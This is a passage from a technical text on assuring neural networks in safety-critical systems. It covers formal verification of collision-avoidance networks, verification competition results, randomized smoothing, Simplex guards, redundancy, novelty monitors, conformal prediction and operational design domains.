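Katz and colleagues tried their program, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft that it is clear of conflict, or that it should turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Its advice originally came from a table of over 2 gigabytes. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each one receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

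Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not exclude faults between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and asked Reluplex to find an input that violated each one. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
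| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | True for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

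Over all ten properties, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 questions in about ten days of computing. It never nested more than 69 splits, because most of the 300 units could be resolved by the relaxation alone. The time depends heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five numbers alters the advice, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

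In the last row of the table, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 violations in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was judged acceptable on closer examination, so Reluplex's answer was correct but the property was stricter than necessary.

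### The tools in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now settle all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They prove 139 of the properties and find counterexamples to the other 47.

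The main track had 24 sets of questions, up from 16 the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Settled by the winner |
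|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

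The sentence filters make up almost a third of all questions, and without them the overall share drops to 91 per cent. The participants also propose the questions and vote on which ones count, so the share doesn't predict how often a tool would succeed on a particular product.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 questions concern changes to a single pixel. Transformers, which in chatbots have billions of weights, use kinds of arithmetic that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, yet the winner left 38 per cent of the questions about them unanswered.

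No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The winner's 80 per cent came entirely from counterexamples, which are slightly altered pictures of signs that a network misclassifies. Two of the three networks classify over 95 per cent of ordinary German test signs correctly.

### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it can have faults too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. These included cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. A last-minute bug caused this in a tool called Agate, which had 955 incorrect answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94, and the winner had one.

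A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is exposed only if another tool finds an input that contradicts it. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, whereas the winner managed 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the designers of this set had removed nearly all images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect. ACT's 200 proofs may still be right, but the competition doesn't establish this.

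Some entries don't strictly prove that a property holds. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Two tools from Vanderbilt University include a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor therefore needs to know how a tool reached the answer "verified".

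To organisers and assessors, the best remedy would be a proof that a much simpler program can check. Gokavarapu describes how a tool could issue such a proof as a certificate. Suppose the tool has to show that *y* cannot reach 1.5 in the small network when *x* is between 0 and 1. A violation would have to satisfy *x* ≤ 1, *y* − *x* ≤ 0 and −*y* ≤ −1.5. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no violation exists. The certificate lists the multiplier for each inequality in the sum, here 1, 1 and 1. A checker only has to multiply and add, however long the tool took to find the multipliers. The competition does not require certificates yet, but Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal.

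Certificates would matter more as people write verifiers with less care or understanding. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without an incorrect answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

### Checking every input

ACAS Xu began as a table of correct answers, which makes another kind of proof possible. Engineers can run a network on every entry in the table and store a correction wherever the network is wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this with HCAS and VCAS, simplified public versions of two collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises on turns, and VCAS on climbing and descending. In flight, the combined system first checks the stored corrections for the current input and uses the network only if it finds none.

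The combined system is guaranteed to give the table's answer on every input in the table. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network only needs more corrections. Overfitting isn't a concern because the network never receives an input outside the table, so Christensen and colleagues train and test it on the same data.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
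| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Table entries in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals of 4.8 and 223 MiB (one MiB is slightly more than a million bytes) with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight computer. But the ACAS X table covers many more situations. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and corrections together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The plain VCAS list would also shrink, to about 17 MiB, if each entry used four bits, which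 are enough to distinguish nine kinds of advice.

Networks might save memory in a full-scale system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. If the networks were wrong as often as in HCAS, and each correction took 13 bytes, the corrections for 40 networks would still fill about 2 gigabytes. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of the real system.

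The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that fall between the table's entries. The combined system rounds each measurement to the nearest entry, while the original tables interpolated between entries. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, and the proof doesn't cover how this affects the advice. Damour and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2021 that used Reluplex and similar tools to prove agreement throughout boxes of continuous inputs, but they did this for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

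The method, like Zhao and colleagues' division of inputs into cells, works only with few inputs. With 40 values per input, three inputs give 64,000 entries and ten give about 10¹⁶. It also requires a reference that gives the right answer for every entry. Collision avoidance has one because engineers can describe an encounter with a few numbers and calculate the best advice from a model of how aircraft move. The network will reproduce any mistakes in that model.

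### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian if and only if the image shows one. To prove that a trained network does this, engineers would have to express "shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why developers train networks for such tasks instead of writing the rule themselves.

They can write a weaker condition, local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from a labelled photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Most of the competition's questions about image classifiers are of this type. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but all of them look almost identical to the original photograph.

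The regions are often tiny. One set of questions in the competition covers a camera moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Others allow each colour value to change by 1, 2 or 8 steps out of 255, while fog or a shadow can change most pixels by far more.

Each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so engineers still have to rely on a sample of images. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to verify, each tested on 10,000 images. A network's certified accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which its local robustness is proved.

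| Data | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 of 255 steps | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The 66.0 per cent is a proportion in a sample. If future images come from the same distribution, engineers can use the binomial formula for held-out tests to be 95 per cent confident that the true proportion is at least about 65 per cent. This claim about future images is statistical, even though each proof is structural.

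Training for provability also makes the networks worse at their ordinary task. The CIFAR-10 network in Bazinet and colleagues' experiment misclassified 5.8 per cent of test images, compared with 16.5 per cent for the network in the first row and 42.8 per cent for the one in the second. Engineers could in principle run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. This would show that small changes don't affect the answer, but not that the answer is right, because a new image has no label. It would also be too slow, since for these networks the verifier failed to reach a result within 1,000 seconds per image on between 1 and 14 per cent of the images.

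Some researchers instead describe realistic images with a few numbers. One set of questions in the competition uses a generator network that produces the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers for the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network with five inputs. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within a given range of those inputs. The winner settled 20 of the 21 questions. Whether such a proof applies to a real road depends on how closely the generated images match real ones, which engineers can only test on samples.

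Text causes the opposite difficulty, because some of the counterexamples a verifier finds may never occur in use. The sentence filters receive each sentence as 30 numbers, and the verifier checks boxes that enclose several rewordings of the same sentence. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence.

### A guarantee made from samples

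Randomised smoothing works with networks far too large for the methods above, but its robustness guarantees apply to a new classifier built from the network, not to the network itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how much an attacker would have to change the image to change that answer.

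Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, and *p* the probability that the network gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, with *p* above one half. If someone changes the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. For a change of size *r*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the probability of that answer falls at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

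where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. This is still above one half as long as

*r* < σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The theorem holds for any network, because it uses only the network's answers. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling and apply the exact binomial limit. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". With 99.9 per cent confidence, *p* is at least 98.9 per cent, so no change smaller than about 1.1 can alter the answer. The theorem is certain, but because the limit on *p* comes from a sample, the guarantee for this image has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

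Sampling also limits the provable distance. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the distance is only 3.8σ, and using a hundred times as many copies raises it to 4.8σ. A larger σ would increase the distance, but too much noise hides what the image shows. If each run takes a thousandth of a second, 100,000 runs take 100 seconds, so a car could not do this for every camera image.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images as both correctly classified and safe from any change smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean distance. A change of 0.5 could alter one colour value by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input by about a third of a brightness step each.

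### Arithmetic on the real chip

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format has no room for the final digit, but 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Graphics processors add long sums in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two chips.

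The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues left exact arithmetic to future work. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They altered images to fool networks that a verifier had declared robust to such changes.

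The 2026 competition had to change its rules for this reason. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it. Now a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software and processor that run the network.

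Engineers can avoid most of the problem by proving a stronger bound than they need. The engine network's output cannot exceed 0.77 in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors of a millionth can't bring it near a threshold of 0.98. Proofs with a narrow margin need a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, the tool in third place, does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers. If engineers store the weights in fewer bits to fit a smaller chip, they should verify the resulting network, because it differs from the original.

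### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers treat a network as a set of constraints and don't use any explanation of how it solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such explanations to shorten proofs of model performance. Their approach comes close to the analysis of individual units and weights that Kurd and Kelly asked for.

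Their networks are one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. But the network appears to work in a simple way, by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, by calculating how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one and how far the remaining numbers could distort the copy in the worst case. This takes far fewer calculations than running every input, but gives only a lower limit on the accuracy.

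Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, but a more faithful explanation of how the network works improved the limit. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A network follows the explained procedure only roughly, and the deviations have no pattern that a short proof could describe. The proof must therefore assume that they all add up in the worst possible way, and the allowance for error grows with every step.

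Later work has still used small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of ReLUs in a network for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each unit adding the area of one rectangle.

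All these tasks have an exact mathematical definition, so the proofs avoid the specification problem. Nobody has yet produced a comparable proof for a network that recognises pedestrians, and with present methods the noise in larger networks would probably make the limits too loose to guarantee anything.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to whole AI systems, including powerful ones. Its framework combines a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the actions meet the specification. The paper argues that tests cannot give enough confidence in a very capable system, and that AI could do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. Vibecheck's second place gives some support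 to the last point, at least for writing verifiers. Critics doubt that the model and the specification are achievable. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can model people, biology or whole societies accurately enough, or measure their current state in enough detail, for strong guarantees about the real world. Supporters answer that the guarantees can be probabilistic and that the first applications can be narrow, with well-understood physics. Collision avoidance is such an application, but even there Katz and colleagues' second property was wrong for 35 of 36 networks. The critics currently have the stronger argument about systems that give medical advice or write software for strangers, because no one has a specification of harm that a verifier could use.

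## Designing the system so that less depends on the network

Formal proof needs a written specification, which nobody has for "pedestrian", and no feasible test can show that a detector fails only once in a billion hours. Engineers faced a similar difficulty before neural networks, when they had to use bought-in programs of unknown origin in critical systems. They designed the rest of the system so that a failure of such a program would do little harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing the same with neural networks.

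### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. The dependability perspective puts as little trust as possible in the network and relies on simpler components around it, at least some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. The trustworthiness perspective tries to justify confidence in the network itself, through careful training, testing and analysis. (The labels are theirs. Dependability engineers normally treat the two words as synonyms.)

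The best argument for the dependability perspective is that a safety claim can hold however badly the network behaves. Nobody then has to understand the weights, and the claim still holds after developers retrain the network. The approach also starts from the harm a particular system could do, which an analysis of the network alone can easily miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and want regulators to examine the deployed system as well as the model.

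One argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that the surrounding components can enforce only conditions that somebody can write down and that the components can check independently. Where no such condition exists, safety depends on the network, however engineers design the rest of the system. The network also has to perform well for the system to be useful, since a car that brakes hard every few minutes is of little use. A third argument is that formal proof already works for small networks with a clear specification.

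Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them, based on how much a design relies on the quality of the network. They complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically what harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. Much of the disagreement is about which systems can have an independent check.

### A guard and a fallback

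The standard design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller that serves as the fallback, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

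Take a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace, a "geofence", which is one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples. A network proposes a speed and direction. Before passing the command to the motors, the guard reads the drone's position from a conventional navigation system and checks that

distance to the fence > *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the highest speed the drone could reach before the fallback takes effect, *t* is the longest possible delay, *a* is the braking deceleration and *e* is the largest position error. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.6 seconds, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres, the limit is 12 + 40 + 3 = 55 metres. At half that speed, it is 19 metres. If the drone comes closer than the limit, the guard disconnects the network and the fallback brakes to a hover.

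The fallback cannot deliver a parcel and doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it fundamental to Simplex that the safe controller, unlike the network, only has to maintain or recover safety. The safe controller can therefore be simple enough for conventional review, tests and proof. Even if the network proposed random directions, the drone would stay inside the fence, though it might well hit a tree there.

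Suppose the network makes the guard intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the guard or fallback fails in one intervention out of 10,000. The drone then leaves the fence once in 10 million hours. That calculation assumes the guard is no more likely to fail when it is needed. A strong tailwind could break the assumption, because it pushes the drone towards the fence and also lengthens the braking distance. The engineers have to find such cases by hazard analysis and design a new switching rule for each system.

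Checks like this can also give early warning. Collisions between a car and pedestrians are rare, but a car that should keep a metre away from them will break that rule more often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording these violations for each car and for the whole fleet. A rise in one car may mean a dirty sensor, while a rise across the fleet may mean that the safety argument is wrong.

### Results from collision avoidance

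In the collision-avoidance design that Christensen and colleagues tested, the stored list of corrections serves as both guard and fallback. Looking up each input in the list adds little delay. On a desktop processor, the combined system took 20 millionths of a second per input for the horizontal version and 46 millionths for the vertical one, while ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for wanting such a list. It compares five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the full tables of correct advice. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the correct advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where the advice was to turn. Some of these mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. An average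 over all situations would hide the lower agreement on turns, because "clear of conflict" covers most of the table.

Boniol and colleagues then replaced the network with binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, in which identical later parts are stored only once. The diagrams are small because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice.

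| Way of storing one ACAS Xu table | Memory | Matches the table exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Yes |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | No |
| Networks with stored corrections | at least 65 MB | Yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes |

The 65 MB figure comes from an earlier study that held one input fixed. The original table also contains a score for every possible piece of advice, while the diagram keeps only the best advice. ACAS Xu needs the scores to avoid several aircraft at once, so the diagrams work only for a single intruder. For that case, though, a network with a guard seems to have no advantage over a design without a network. The diagrams were also faster on average than the networks on every processor tested.

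Even an exact copy of the reference tables would repeat any errors in them. Four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks fail somewhere in the tables. They had checked several of them on only one network, so some of the failures may mean that the property was never suitable for the whole system. A guard can't determine whether the table or the property is right, so a person has to decide.

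### The guard also has to see

A geofence is easy to guard because a navigation system can find the drone's position without a neural network. A car is harder to guard because the guard needs to know what is on the road. Typically, a perception system turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals into a model of the surroundings, with the position and probable movement of each object. A conventional guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough braking distance to every object in the model. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the model doesn't include her, and the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

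A self-driving car also has to work out where the things it detects are going. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar's classification then alternated between "other" and vehicle before changing to bicycle, unknown, and bicycle again. Bloomfield and Rushby say the car never worked out her path because the classification kept changing. They add that companies now use better ways to combine sensors, but that nobody knows how to assure these methods.

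One way to depend less on the network is to add a guard that uses a much simpler picture of the surroundings. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider automatic emergency braking that uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and the physics of braking. They think engineers could give strong assurance for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But the brakes may come on unnecessarily or much too hard, and can cause a collision from behind. Braking also does nothing about many other hazards. One American study needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers.

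A further layer can make these harsh interventions rarer. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A separate safety system, with its own network and a simpler model of the road, could change lanes earlier as a precaution. Nuclear power stations have similar layers of control, limitation and shutdown systems.

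Nobody has to show that the middle layer is extremely reliable. If the main system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the middle layer catches 99 in 100, the emergency system has to act once in 100,000 miles. This makes the car more comfortable, but the safety argument still depends on emergency braking handling whatever the middle layer misses, and it may not handle a pedestrian who steps out from the side.

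### When two channels fail together

If one network cannot be reliable enough, engineers can use two and let the car brake when either reports an obstacle. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000. As with the three modules of the unstaffed train, the benefit depends on how many failures have a common cause:

| Share of each channel's failures common to both | Chance that both miss an obstacle |
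|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

Two copies of the same network belong in the last row, because they give the same answer to the same input. *GURU* notes that in nuclear control systems, the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by identical copies. The usual defence is to build the channels differently.

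According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested this defence on conventional software in the 1980s. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the conclusion.

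Separate teams can make the same mistake, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Difficulty alone is enough to link failures. Take two pedestrian detectors that each miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 5 per cent in fog, and suppose their misses are independent within each kind of weather. If 1 per cent of pedestrians appear in fog, each detector misses 0.149 per cent overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both miss about 2 pedestrians in a million. The true figure is

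0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.05² ≈ 26 in a million

which is twelve times as many, and almost all of them are in fog.

Networks that learn from the same photographs can also all pick up the same misleading clue, such as the ink marks around skin lesions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes linked faults as common in learned components and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A radar and a camera share fewer causes of failure than two networks using the same camera, though heavy snow may affect both sensors.

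When networks have fairly high error rates, engineers can measure how often two of them make the same errors. If two detectors each miss 1,000 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians, they would share about 10 misses if their errors were independent. If they share 300, the second detector catches only 70 per cent of the pedestrians the first one misses, and the pair misses 0.3 per cent of all the pedestrians. This is an ordinary held-out test of the pair and has the same limits as any other held-out test.

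The same measurement is impractical for very reliable channels. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, in a system that fails when two of them fail at the same time. If the versions failed independently, the system's failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If shared faults cause a system failure every 10 million hours, the true rate is over 300 times higher, but a hundred-year test still has a 92 per cent chance of showing no failure.

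Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can validate independence at these levels. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a driverless taxi, and ask whether any test set would have included that. They still recommend using different channels, because there is little doubt that doing so usually improves reliability. But nobody can say how much it improves reliability in a given system, so an assessor should accept the measured failure rate of the pair rather than the product of the two channels' separate rates.

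### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

The Aston assessors criticised Questar for classifying unfamiliar brain recordings as "wakefulness" without any warning. In 1994 Christopher Bishop, also at Aston, proposed a method he called novelty detection. It estimates the density p(*x*) of the training inputs, which Fischer later needed for his probability of failure. When a new input falls where the density is below a chosen threshold, the system treats the network's answer as unreliable, and a fallback or a person can take over.

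Density is hard to estimate for images, which have thousands of dimensions, so some monitors track the activity of the network's units instead. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes one that stores the patterns of active and inactive units that occur on the training data. In use, it warns when a new pattern isn't close enough to any stored one. Audi used a proprietary version of the toolkit on a component for automated motorway driving.

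In the four-unit engine network, such a monitor can warn about ordinary inputs and miss faulty ones. Suppose the training data produced only the patterns of tests A to D. An input of speed 0.6 and fuel flow 0.4 activates all four units, which is a new pattern, so the monitor gives a warning even though both values are ordinary. Now suppose a broken sensor reports a speed of 5, five times the maximum, with no fuel flow. This activates h₁ and g₁, as in test B, so the monitor gives no warning, although a simple range check would catch the error. Cheng and colleagues guarantee that an accepted pattern resembles one from training, but not that the network's answer is right. Their paper reports no miss rate.

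A good monitor could nevertheless help a great deal. On the foggy coast where 20 per cent of images show fog, the detector got 1.08 per cent of images wrong. If a monitor hands 19 out of 20 foggy images to a safe fallback, and the detector does no worse than before on the rest, wrong answers drop to

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.13%

of all images. In exchange, the fallback is in charge for 19 per cent of them. The monitor does nothing about errors in clear weather, where the inputs look familiar.

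The threshold of a monitor that flags unfamiliar images is a compromise between raising false alarms and missing unfamiliar images. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one familiar image in 100 gives a false alarm about every ten seconds. To give only one false alarm an hour, it can flag no more than one familiar image in 36,000, and a threshold that permissive will let through more unfamiliar images.

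Engineers can only find out how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor misses by testing it. If a monitor flags all of 300 randomly chosen snowy images, the zero-failure rule gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1 per cent on its miss rate. That limit applies only to snow like that in the test. A monitor is mainly meant to catch inputs that nobody anticipated, and engineers can't draw a random sample of those. Confidence in the monitor is therefore also statistical, and it rests on less suitable data than the network's own test did.

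### Giving a set of answers

Another way to handle doubtful inputs is to let the system give more than one answer. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that holds for any network. The engineers take *n* labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the network did badly. They put the scores in order and choose a permitted error rate α. The threshold *q* is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input *x*, the system returns the set *C*(*x*) of all answers whose score is at most *q*, and

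P(the right answer is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α = 1 per cent, *q* is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every answer to which the network assigns at least 7 per cent confidence. If the network assigns 80 per cent confidence to "no pedestrian" and 20 per cent to "pedestrian" for an image, the set contains both answers, and the car can slow down.

The proof assumes only that the *n* examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, it has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 990. Independent inputs from one distribution are exchangeable. If the calibration images come from an inland city and the new images from a foggy coast, the assumption fails and the guarantee no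 longer holds, but nothing in the output shows this.

Like an overall error rate, the guarantee is an average. If only 1 per cent of images show a pedestrian, the system could leave "pedestrian" out of the set every time and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating on pedestrians separately solves this, provided there are enough labelled pedestrians. α also cannot be lower than 1/(*n* + 1) unless the system returns every possible answer. A useful guarantee of one error in a million therefore needs about a million labelled examples, so conformal prediction is limited by the same shortage of data as a held-out test.

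### Narrowing the operating domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system may operate, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 30 miles an hour. Restricting this domain removes hazards and leaves less to test. Cheng and colleagues describe motorway driving by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 combinations. Six photographs of different conditions cover 8.3 per cent of them. Excluding rain, darkness and wet roads leaves 12 combinations.

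Restricting the conditions in which a system may operate limits the service it can provide. A car that may not drive in fog is useless for much of the year on a foggy coast. The system must also recognise when it is leaving its domain, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this recognition needs assurance as well. Fog can form during a journey, so the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control from anywhere on its route.

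Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the domain into very small subdomains, each with a guard suited to it. Radar with emergency braking might be enough in city traffic, while a motorway guard could use longer-range cameras and reduce speed gently. This should make false alarms rarer and interventions milder. But a selector has to recognise the current conditions, and if it gets them wrong, it switches on the wrong guard. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, though they claim only that it is conceivable.

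Changing the service can sometimes remove the need for difficult perception. An automated shuttle bus that shares the road with cars and pedestrians has to recognise them. On its own fenced-off track, it could use much simpler sensors and a conventional guard, but the operator would have to build the track, and passengers would have to walk to it.

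## What certification authorities ask for and accept

An aircraft maker that wants to put a neural network on board must show a public authority that the network is safe enough before the aircraft carries passengers. If the maker can't, the authority refuses approval without having to prove that the network is dangerous. Aviation authorities have described in unusual detail which arguments about a network they would accept, and most of these are statistical.

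### The W-shaped process

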